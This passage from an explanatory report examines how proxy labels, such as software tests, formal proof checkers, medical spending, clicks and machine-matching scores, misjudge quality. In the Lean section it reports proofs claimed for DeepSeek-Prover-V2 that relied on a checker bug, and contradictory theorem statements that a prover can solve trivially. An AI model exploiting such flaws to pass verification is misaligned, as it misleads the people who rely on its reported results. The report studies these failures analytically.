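The tendency of tests to accept too much therefore holds better for short exercises than for real projects. Developers write a project's tests to confirm one particular existing change. Such tests can depend on arbitrary details of that change and still miss most of the ways a different change could be wrong.

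### Correct code that maintainers would reject

A patch can also meet every requirement in the issue and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions. Its passing label is an error if the target is code that maintainers would accept, but not if the target is simply working code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared the two targets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts and judged none of them ready to merge into the project. They recorded these problems:

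| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt ready, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job. The sample included only four passing attempts, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

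In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 265 passing patches by five AI models and 47 patches by people that the projects had merged years before. They didn't know which were which. They accepted 68% of the human patches and about 38% of the AI patches (the second figure is inferred from METR's figures).

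Even merged patches passed review only 68% of the time, so METR divides the AI rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing, which gives about 56%. This is the correction for class-conditional noise with a false negative rate of 32% and a false positive rate of zero. If the maintainers also accept some patches they shouldn't, the true share is lower. With a false positive rate of 10%, it would be 48%. METR itself says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

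The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the issue, so the result mixes both kinds of failure. The balance also varied between models. For example, the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. But METR also helped the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a problem that all four passing attempts in the 2025 study had. None of the models is newer than September 2025, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems, so the 2026 rate for newer models could be quite different.

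METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for 1 of 27 issues. This seems at odds with OpenAI's audit, but with only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

### Detectors that rank coding attempts

Zeng and colleagues and Shum and colleagues trained their detectors on test results, but researchers trained models to rank patches before coding agents existed. Qi and colleagues describe Prophet, which learned the features of successful patches from the histories of open-source projects and used them to rank candidate repairs. Its training examples were human-written changes, so its labels did not depend on a test suite. Prophet found correct patches for 14 of the 105 faults, compared with GenProg's 2. However, it also searched a different set of candidates, and the correct patches it found for these faults were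 outside the set GenProg could reach, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the ranking contributed. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) describes later models trained on features of Java patches to predict whether a passing patch is correct.

The effect of faulty tests on a detector depends on whether it can predict the fault. If test suites generally omit rare inputs, programs that mishandle those inputs get positive labels across many tasks, and the detector learns to rate such programs as good, which is proxy mismatch. But a detector can't predict an arbitrary requirement, such as the name `get_annotation`, from an issue that doesn't reveal it. A detector trained on many other issues will probably give a working patch with a different name a high score, and so be more accurate than the label. It loses this advantage if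 its training set contains many attempts at the same issue, because it can then learn which name passes.

A third case is code quality. In METR's 2025 table, passing and failing attempts have quality problems at similar rates. If that holds more widely, test results contain almost no information about documentation or style, and training on them would not teach a detector to score the tidier of two working patches higher.

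The code itself may contain enough information to do better. In a side experiment, Zhang asked strong language models to read programs that had passed the original MBPP tests, without running them. GPT-5.6 separated the truly wrong programs from the correct ones with an AUC of about 0.96. A detector trained on the original test results can't learn this distinction from those results, because both kinds of program have the same label. However, the small models had written those programs. When two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged their own or each other's programs, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.64. The two sets of programs differ in other ways too, but a detector for strong coding agents probably faces the harder task.

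If a detector predicted test results perfectly, about one in nine of the passing patches it chose would still be wrong, at the rate Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated. The maintainers in METR's study would accept well under half of all the patches it chose. To find out how many of a detector's extra fixes are real, someone has to review the chosen patches or run tests that weren't used to produce the labels.

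### What a formal proof establishes

A proof can cover all the inputs that tests leave out. Nobody can prove that `is_leap` follows the calendar's rule for every year, because it gets 1900 wrong. But somebody first has to write the rule in a formal language, and if they write "a leap year is a year divisible by 4", a valid proof can show that the faulty function follows it.

Proof checkers such as Lean leave the same gap in mathematics. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, can verify a proof of a formal statement but can't check whether the statement means what its writer intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. Their automatic checks covered 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and produced 4,833 findings. The checks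 proved that 398 of these were faults, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The rest are warnings, some of them false alarms, and many problems appear in several versions, so neither number gives an error rate.

Many faults come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. As a result, $a-b+b=a$ no longer always holds, since $a=2$ and $b=3$ give 3, and $a-b$ can equal zero when $a$ and $b$ differ. The statement that $a-b$ is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic, becomes true. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0.

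Other faults come from the translation. One problem in CombiBench, a collection on combinatorics, assumed that no number smaller than $N$ was a period of a certain word. Under the definition in use, 0 is a period of every word, so the assumption could never hold. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could solve the problem in a line or two without doing any combinatorics. Another formal statement included an inequality to prove but left out the second half of the question, which was to determine when the two sides are equal. A problem in ProverBench had two variables swapped in the original English, so even a perfect translation would have been wrong.

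Auditors also find it difficult to judge whether a statement is faithful. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing assumption is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the textbook's condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the theorem is still true without it if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does.

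A misstated theorem, like a wrong answer key, affects the labels for every attempt at the problem. If the statement is unprovable, the checker rejects every proof, including one that solves the intended problem. If its assumptions contradict each other, a trivial proof gets a positive label. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that correcting misstated theorems could raise or lower a prover's score.

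The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the community has released a stricter checking program, but neither can correct a formal statement that doesn't express the intended theorem.

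Experts could vet the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis by hand because it was a single short statement. Training needs thousands of formal statements, so developers are tempted to have a model write them. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates proposed answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, so about one in six was wrong even though its Lean translation had a valid proof.

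## Spending and clicks as labels for need and value

People write answer keys and software tests to grade something, but insurers record bills to pay them, and websites log clicks routinely. These records take very little effort to collect as labels because they already exist for millions of people. However, they also reflect the process that produced them. For example, an insurer has a bill only if the patient got to a doctor, and a website logs a click only if somebody saw the link.

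### Medical spending as a label for medical need

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find suitable patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one widely used product. (The synthetic hospital data that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used came from this audit.)

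Ideally, a programme would enrol the patients who benefit most, but that requires estimating its effect on each patient. Health systems assume instead that the sickest patients benefit most, so they only have to predict need. Databases don't record need, so the manufacturer's algorithm predicts a patient's total medical spending next year from last year's insurance claims.

Spending was a reasonable label for need, because sicker people get more care on average and the programmes are partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by how well products predicted costs when it evaluated ten leading ones.

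The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrollment. If a patient scored above the 55th, the software prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

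The gap arose because hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues list likely reasons from earlier research, including difficulty with transport, work or childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own biases. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit with receiving care late.

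Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs didn't help. Someone who struggles to see a doctor has small bills this year and probably will next year too, so a good predictor of spending gives that person a low score.

### Why ordinary validation passed

The problem with this algorithm was its label, spending, which it predicted well for both Black and White patients. A developer who tested it on new spending data would have found almost nothing wrong, even when testing each race separately. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

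Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) prove a general result about such cases in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*. Suppose label errors depend only on the true class and the group, and error rates differ between groups. If a score then corresponds to the same chance of a positive label in every group, the chance of the true property at that score will generally differ across groups.

For example, suppose we use high spending as the label for great need, with the same error rates as in the cardiovascular example: a false positive rate of 5% for everyone, and a false negative rate of 15% for White patients and 45% for Black patients. When a model correctly predicts a 40% chance of high spending, the chance of great need is 44% for White patients but 70% for Black patients. The model would still pass a fairness check that compares its scores with spending.

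Doctors who reviewed the referred patients corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each score band.

### Choosing a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the top 3% of held-out patients under each model.

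| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for about 40% more of the hospital's chronic illness. The model predicted total costs less accurately, but the selected patients' share of avoidable costs, which a care programme has some hope of reducing, hardly changed. Even a hospital that cared only about saving money would therefore have had little reason to prefer total costs as the label.

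The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With the same input data and training process, a new label that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The new labels are also flawed, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a diagnosis. The barriers that lower Black patients' spending probably leave some of their illnesses undiagnosed too. If so, the true gap in health is larger than the measured one, and a model trained on diagnoses still underestimates how sick some patients are. The audit also doesn't establish whether the programme helps the sickest patients most.

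### Clicks and the position of a result

Search engine developers face a similar choice of label. They can pay experts to judge whether each result is relevant to a query, or use clicks. Clicks are free, and they come from the person who typed the query, whereas an expert has to guess what that person wanted. In some settings, such as searching someone's private files, experts can't judge the results.

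People click on what they see, and they mostly see the top of the list. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (first published in 2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017) tracked people's eyes as they searched and compared their clicks with manual judgements of relevance. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased. A click is hard to interpret as an absolute judgement that a result is relevant, but relative preferences inferred from clicks were reasonably accurate on average.

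We can infer a user's preferences from the search results they skip. Someone who passes over the top four results and clicks the fifth probably saw the first four and preferred the fifth. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, a follow-up, found that this method also works for comparing results from successive queries when a user rephrases a search.

However, this method can only produce evidence against the existing order. A click on the top result implies no preference, because the user may not have looked any further. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that models trained on these preferences therefore tend to reverse the ranking. They propose giving more weight to clicks on results the user was less likely to see.

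In their simplest model, a user clicks a result if and only if the user sees it and finds it relevant. Let $p_r$ be the chance that a user looks at rank $r$, which they call the propensity. Then

$$P(\text{click}) = p_r \times P(\text{relevant})$$

and counting each click as $1/p_r$ clicks cancels the effect of position on average. This is inverse propensity weighting, the same idea that Guerdan, Coston and colleagues used to make up for patients whom a past decision had removed from the data.

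Suppose every user sees rank 1 and a fifth of users see rank 5. Result A, at rank 1, is relevant to 30% of users, and result B, at rank 5, is relevant to 60%. In 1,000 searches, A gets 300 clicks and B gets 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 120. A model trained on raw clicks would rank A above B, and 10,000 searches would only add evidence for the same wrong ranking. Weighting each click by the inverse of the share of users who see that rank gives 300/1 = 300 for A and 120/0.2 = 600 for B, which recovers the true shares of 30% and 60%.

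To estimate the propensities, the search engine can swap two results for a small random sample of users. If 30% of users click result A at rank 1 and 6% click it at rank 5, then $p_5$ is a fifth of $p_1$. The ranking depends only on these ratios. Joachims and colleagues ran this experiment for a week on a search engine for scientific articles and found that the lowest propensity among the top 21 ranks was about 0.12, so a click at that rank counts as about eight clicks.

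Large weights make the estimates unstable because a few rare clicks can dominate them. In simulations based on human relevance ratings, the unweighted method did better on small datasets, though capping the weights reduced this advantage. With more data, the weighted method performed nearly as well as a model trained on the complete human ratings, while the unweighted method barely improved. The weighted method also beat the existing hand-tuned ranking on the live search engine.

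### What a corrected click still measures

Joachims and colleagues also allow for users who click on irrelevant results or ignore relevant ones. They treat these errors as class-conditional noise, which preserves the ranking as long as users are more likely to click on a relevant result than an irrelevant one. In simulation, the method still worked well when nearly 60% of clicks were on irrelevant results.

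But this kind of noise requires all irrelevant results to be equally tempting. Suppose result C has a sensational headline, so that 60% of the people who see it click on it, but only 10% find it useful. At a rank that a quarter of users see, it gets 150 clicks in 1,000 searches, which the weights turn into 600. It now ties with B, which is useful to six times as many people. The weighting correctly estimates how many people would click on C if everyone saw it, but that number overstates C's value. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explicitly states the underlying assumption that users who click on a document reveal that it is relevant.

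Propensity weighting therefore corrects the bias in what people had a chance to click, but not the difference between clicking something and valuing it, because nothing in a click log distinguishes B from C.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media platforms depend even more heavily on such labels. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a general goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't determine which posts to show each user. Platforms therefore predict how each user will engage with each post, such as by liking, replying, reposting or lingering.

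Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's engagement-based algorithm gives users what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then went through all the tweets in random order and answered whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, with "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

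The algorithm's choices scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets. The political tweets it chose scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. Overall, the tweets it chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

These differences in stated preference are small in absolute terms. In the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues, the averages are 0.51 for recent tweets and 0.53 for the algorithm's choices. For political tweets they are 0.52 and 0.47, a drop equivalent to about three in every 100 tweets changing from "yes" to "no". Users welcomed most of what they saw either way, so engagement has some value as a label. But the algorithm could choose from far more tweets than the latest ten, and users rated its choices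 almost no higher. Its errors also depended on the subject of the tweet, as in proxy mismatch, so a better predictor of engagement would not remove them.

Milli and colleagues also reranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side was about as common as before. Stated preference is therefore a questionable target for anyone who hopes to improve public debate.

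More recently, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. The researchers used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed, then estimated which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post.

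Users' rankings of their own values correlated on average at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The negative correlation came mostly from Democrats, whose correlation was −0.23. For Republicans it was −0.04, and slightly positive in a replication.

How well engagement reflected users' own values also depended on the kind of engagement. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight if all other engagement were likes.

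Epstein and colleagues suggest that these replies teach the algorithm to promote posts its users disagree with. They haven't tested this experimentally, and their engagement data contain only 961 actions by 149 people, so the figures for replies are probably based on a few dozen cases.

### Whether behaviour reveals preferences better than surveys

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. People give up nothing by answering a survey. Their answers may not predict their behaviour, and may reflect what they think they ought to want. On this view, people who say they dislike political fights but read them every day actually enjoy them.

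Experiments give this view some support. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected results from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts per day. (The normal feeds in these comparisons also used signals other than engagement, so the whole effect may not be due to engagement.)

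The Twitter audit can't refute this view by itself. If users were embarrassed to admit that they enjoy angry political tweets, the survey would have produced the same result.

The more serious problem is that people's short-term behaviour conflicts with their long-term behaviour. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back. Facebook removed some of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, then recovered and overtook that of a comparison group within three months.

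These results show, without relying on surveys, that clicks and short-term activity can be poor proxies even for people's own later choices. Anyone who prefers behaviour to surveys still has to choose which behaviour to use as the label, just as the hospital had to choose between total and avoidable costs. Long-term use is the easiest choice to defend, although people can also keep returning to a platform out of habit.

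Surveys also carry information that engagement lacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking partly by predicted survey answers can make users more likely to return, which suggests that the answers aren't just what users think they should say. The main drawback of surveys is that answers are scarce, because platforms ask only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of posts. Platforms then train models to predict everyone else's answers, but one platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. Most large platforms still rank mainly by engagement.

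## Image quality defined by how well a machine can use the image

Medical spending and clicks are proxies because they stand for things that exist apart from them. But when a fingerprint image exists only for software to match, the matching outcome defines its quality. If the software never matches it, the image is bad, even if it looks crisp to everyone.

We can tell which case applies by asking whether to trust the outcome or a well-informed person when the two disagree about an item. If a doctor finds that a patient with low medical bills is very ill, we should trust the doctor. But if the software can't match a fingerprint that an expert admires, the software's result should count for more, provided that the same software will go on using the image. Most of the difficulty with detectors deliberately trained on machine performance arises because that condition may not hold.

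### Fingerprints that software can match

In 2004 the American standards agency NIST released NFIQ, the first publicly available tool for scoring fingerprint images, followed by NFIQ 2 in 2016. Visa and border systems, Interpol and India's national identity programme use NFIQ scores to spot images likely to cause problems, so an operator can take another print while the person is still there.

Tabassi, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *NFIQ 2 NIST Fingerprint Image Quality*, start from an international standard that separates three components of quality. Character describes the finger itself (a scarred finger has poor character), fidelity is how closely the image resembles the finger, and utility is the image's predicted effect on a recognition system. NFIQ 2 predicts utility, which can be low even when fidelity is high, as in a sharp image of a badly scarred finger.

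The labels come from matchers, commercial programs that compare two fingerprint images and return a similarity score. When both images show the same finger, the result is called a genuine score, and it should be high. The training set has two classes:

- An image has high utility if its genuine scores were in the top tenth for every matcher and the 2004 tool confidently gave it the best of its five grades.
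- An image has low utility if the matchers failed to recognise the finger and the 2004 tool confidently gave it the worst grade. A matcher fails when the genuine score is below the threshold at which it would wrongly match 1 in 10,000 pairs of different fingers.

A genuine score comes from a pair of images, so either image may have caused a failed match. The old tool's grade probably helps to identify which one, because a very low grade makes it more likely that the graded image was the cause. But the rule also excludes every image whose grade from the old tool was badly wrong, so NFIQ 2 had little chance to learn from the old tool's worst errors.

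These rules produced 3,334 images of high utility and 3,295 of low utility. NIST's team described each image with 14 kinds of measurement, chosen from 155 candidates, such as the regularity of the ridges and the number of points where ridges end or fork. They then trained a random forest of 100 decision trees, each of which learns from a random sample of the images and considers 10 randomly chosen measurements at each split. The forest outputs the probability that an image belongs to the high class, and NFIQ 2 multiplies it by 100 to get the score. A score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of a match. Finding that chance requires measuring separately how often images with a given score match.

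The forest learned only from extreme cases, so its scores for ordinary images are interpolations. Tabassi and colleagues checked these scores on 99,797 other randomly chosen images and found that higher quality scores were associated with higher genuine scores.

### Why NIST used several matchers

Suppose one matcher copes badly with very dry fingers and the others cope well. A detector trained on that matcher alone would learn that dry prints are bad, and an agency with a different matcher would send people back for pointless second scans. Tabassi, Flanagan and colleagues (2016), in *The push towards zero error biometrics*, specify that an image had to qualify with all the matchers to enter either class. The dry prints would then fall out of the training set, since one matcher rejects them and the others don't. (The 2004 tool used three matchers. The 2016 presentation gives seven for NFIQ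 2, while the 2021 report's breakdown of the training set shows six.)

The size of the high class suggests that the matchers have a lot in common. If the six matchers' scores were unrelated, an image would have a one-in-a-million chance of being in the top tenth for all six. NIST found thousands of such images in a pool of at most about a million same-finger comparisons. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to use NFIQ 2 with another matcher. But the agreement rule can't remove a weakness that all the matchers share and that future matchers may not have.

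NIST tested the scores with rejection curves, which plot a matcher's error rate on the remaining image pairs against the share of pairs discarded for low quality. Each pair gets the lower of its two images' quality scores, and the testers discard the lowest-scoring pairs first. Suppose a matcher compares 1,000 pairs of images of the same finger, with its threshold set so that it wrongly rejects 100 of them, and the testers then discard 100 pairs. A perfect detector would leave no failures. A detector that caught 60 of the failures would leave 40 among 900 pairs, or 4.4%. A useless detector would discard pairs at random and leave about 90 failures, so the error rate would stay at 10%.

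NFIQ 2's curves were closer to the perfect curve than its predecessor's. But in the report's main example, some of the training labels had come from the same two matchers, and the images came from a collection that was also a source of training images, so the example is weaker evidence of how NFIQ 2 performs with unfamiliar matchers. It is still a fair kind of test because matching, unlike medical spending, is the target itself.

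The definition of quality still applies only to a narrow range of images. NIST says NFIQ 2 should not be used to score images at resolutions other than 500 dots per inch, or images from other kinds of sensor, such as capacitive ones.

### Ultrasound images that a network can read

NIST used existing matchers without changing them. In *Learning image quality assessment by reinforcing task amenable data selection*, Saeed, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a quality detector together with the machine that uses the images. The detector measures what they call task amenability, meaning how useful an image is for a particular task.

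They used 6,712 ultrasound images from 259 patients who were about to have a guided prostate biopsy. One task was to decide whether an image showed the prostate, and the other was to outline it. Three researchers supplied the correct answers by majority vote. A task network learns the task, while a second network, the controller, gives each image a quality score from 0 to 1:

1. The controller scores a batch of training images, and each score is that image's chance of selection.
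2. The task network trains on the selected images.
3. The task network attempts a separate set of validation images, and its performance becomes the controller's reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to favour the selections that led to better performance.

If $L$ is the task network's error on an image and $h(x)$ the controller's score, the controller's aim is

$$\min_h\; E\bigl[L\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)\,h(x)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[h(x)] \ge c > 0$$

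Without the constraint, the controller could bring the total to zero by scoring every image 0, which would reject them all. The constraint keeps the average score at or above $c$. If two images have errors of 0.9 and 0.1 and $c$ is 0.5, the best choice is to score the first 0 and the second 1.

Saeed and colleagues tried three versions of the reward, which differ in how they use the validation images. The table shows results on 1,000 test images, after the controller rejected the worst 5% for the first task and the worst 15% for the second. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines as twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas. Kappa measures how well the controller agrees with human quality labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

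| Validation images behind the reward | Accuracy | Kappa | Dice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller, nothing rejected | 0.897 | – | 0.815 | – |
| Only images that people had marked as good | 0.935 | 0.75 | 0.890 | 0.63 |
| All images, weighted by the controller's scores | 0.926 | 0.51 | 0.893 | 0.48 |
| Only images that the controller scored highly | 0.913 | 0.30 | 0.865 | 0.37 |

An accuracy of 0.897 means about 103 errors in 1,000 images. After 50 images are rejected, an accuracy of 0.935 means about 62 errors in the remaining 950. If the task network had stayed the same, it would have gotten about 41 of the 50 rejected images wrong. But it had also been trained on selected images, which may account for some of the improvement.

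In most of the tests, performance peaked and then fell as the controller rejected more images. If the controller's scores ranked images perfectly by difficulty, performance would never fall, because each rejected image would be at least as hard as those that remained. The controller seems to be good at finding the worst images but unreliable at ranking the rest.

### When the machine and people disagree

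The human quality labels recorded whether people thought an image's quality would interfere with each task. If only the task network will use the images, these labels may be a worse proxy for usefulness than the network's own results. Noise far from the prostate can make an image look poor without affecting the outline, and a network may perform poorly on an image that looks fine.

The table partly supports this view. Between the first and second versions of the reward, agreement with people fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on the first task, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But agreement was lowest for the third version, which also performed significantly worse than the other two, so low agreement doesn't by itself show that the controller selects useful images better than people do. A more direct test would reject the images that people had rated poorly and measure the task network's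 accuracy on the rest, but Saeed and colleagues don't report one.

The controller's scores also contain some human error, because people drew the outlines that define success. If an outline is wrong, a good network's output will not match it, and the controller may learn to give images of that kind low scores.

The scores also depend on the network that produced them. Saeed and colleagues used one standard network design for each task, and another design may perform poorly on different images. They did not require several networks to agree, as NIST did with matchers. A hospital that replaced its outlining software would have to check whether the old quality scores still predicted the new software's mistakes. If they didn't, the scores would be only a proxy, and a detector trained on them would have learned the old software's quirks too.

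### A bad image or a difficult patient

An operator can't tell from a low utility score alone whether to take another image, because the cause may be a poor image or a subject that is difficult in any image. A scarred finger gives poor prints every time, and a very small tumour is hard to outline on any scan. Saeed, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Image quality assessment by overlapping task-specific and task-agnostic measures*, tried to separate the two causes for the task of outlining tumours, using magnetic resonance scans from 850 prostate cancer patients.

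They added a general quality score that does not depend on the task. The score comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and tends to reproduce random noise and unusual defects badly. Images with large reconstruction errors therefore get low scores. A new controller then learns from a reward that weights task performance by $\phi$ and the general score by $1-\phi$.

The task-specific and general scores agreed no better than chance (kappa was below 0.001). A network trained and tested without selection had a Dice score of 0.354. With 10% of the scans rejected, the Dice score was 0.367 using the general score and 0.415 using the task-specific one. About a third of the task-specific gain came from training on selected scans, since the network trained on them had a Dice score of 0.375 with no test scans rejected.

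A mixed score with $\phi = 0.9$ reached only 0.388, but it is meant to identify scans worth repeating. The task-specific score rejects difficult patients along with bad scans, while the mixed score should be lowest for scans whose defects harm the task, which a new scan might fix. The evidence for this is a handful of example images, with no repeat scans. If each of the two original scores rejected a tenth of the 128 test patients and the rejections overlapped only by chance, just one or two patients would be rejected by both, so the test set probably contained few scans of the kind the mixed score is meant to find.

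An experienced radiologist also reviewed 20 scans without knowing their general scores. The radiologist agreed with seven of the eight high scores. Of the 12 scans with low scores, three had problems that might affect diagnosis, six had minor problems and three had almost none. The general score seems to detect defects, but most of those it found in this sample were minor.

### When a person uses the image

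Experts can influence a quality score without rating any images. Saeed, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptable image quality assessment using meta-reinforcement learning of task amenability*, trained a controller and task network on answers from three non-specialists, then adapted both to answers that a urologist had reviewed and corrected. They had 6,644 ultrasound images from 249 patients. With 5% of the test images rejected, the results were:

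| Expert answers used | Accuracy | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.908 | 0.857 |
| About 20% | 0.925 | 0.873 |
| About 30% | 0.926 | 0.888 |
| All, with no non-specialist answers | 0.932 | 0.894 |

The difference from full expert training was no longer statistically significant at 20% for the first task and 30% for the second. But the urologist's answers were about where the prostate was, so the adapted score still measures how well a network, rather than a urologist, can use an image.

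Clinicians' ratings of medical images can also mislead, even when clinicians are the ones using the images. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), staff at the American medical regulator, compares three measures of medical image quality that don't always agree: how well readers perform a task with the images, how highly readers rate them, and numerical metrics such as average pixel error.

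Their clearest example is a study of CT scans in which three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the liver. The readers gave low-dose scans reconstructed by AI an average of 3.6 out of 5, and conventional standard-dose scans 3.4. The AI scans also had a better signal-to-noise ratio. Yet the readers found only 136 of 161 lesions (84.5%) on the AI scans, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the conventional ones. The study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so it can't show which change made the readers miss more lesions. It does show that people's performance with an image can be a better label than their opinion of it, even when people are the users.

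Numerical measures can fail in the same way. Delfino and colleagues describe a brain scan with an artificial lesion, reconstructed from fewer measurements than usual to imitate a faster scan. At eight times the normal speed, the AI reconstruction lost the lesion but still looked good enough for diagnosis. It also had a lower pixel error than a conventional reconstruction at four times the speed, which showed the lesion. A small lesion covers few pixels, so losing it adds little to the average error.

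Task-based tests need readers, experts and reliable ground truth. Delfino and colleagues also warn that performance on one task may not carry over to another. Radiologists use the same scan to answer many questions, and an image good enough for outlining a prostate may still not show a tumour inside it.

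## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to satisfy the labels

Suppose a detector accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. As with software tests, how far a developer can trust an accepted output depends on how many were good to begin with:

| Out of 10,000 outputs | If 10% are good | If 1% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 900 | 90 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 450 | 495 |
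| Share of accepted outputs that are good | 67% | 15% |

The detector is 18 times as likely to accept a good output as a bad one, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is good by 18. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 5.5.

A developer can let the model keep generating outputs until the detector accepts one. An output accepted after many attempts is no more likely to be good than one accepted on the first, because every attempt has the same chances. If 1% of attempts are good, the detector accepts one after about 17 attempts on average, and the accepted output is bad 85% of the time.

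### Stricter cutoffs and larger samples

Most detectors give a score, so the developer can also raise the cutoff. Suppose a higher cutoff accepts 45% of good outputs and 0.5% of bad ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an output is good by 90. If 1% of attempts are good, 48% of accepted outputs are good, but the developer needs about 106 attempts per accepted output instead of 17.

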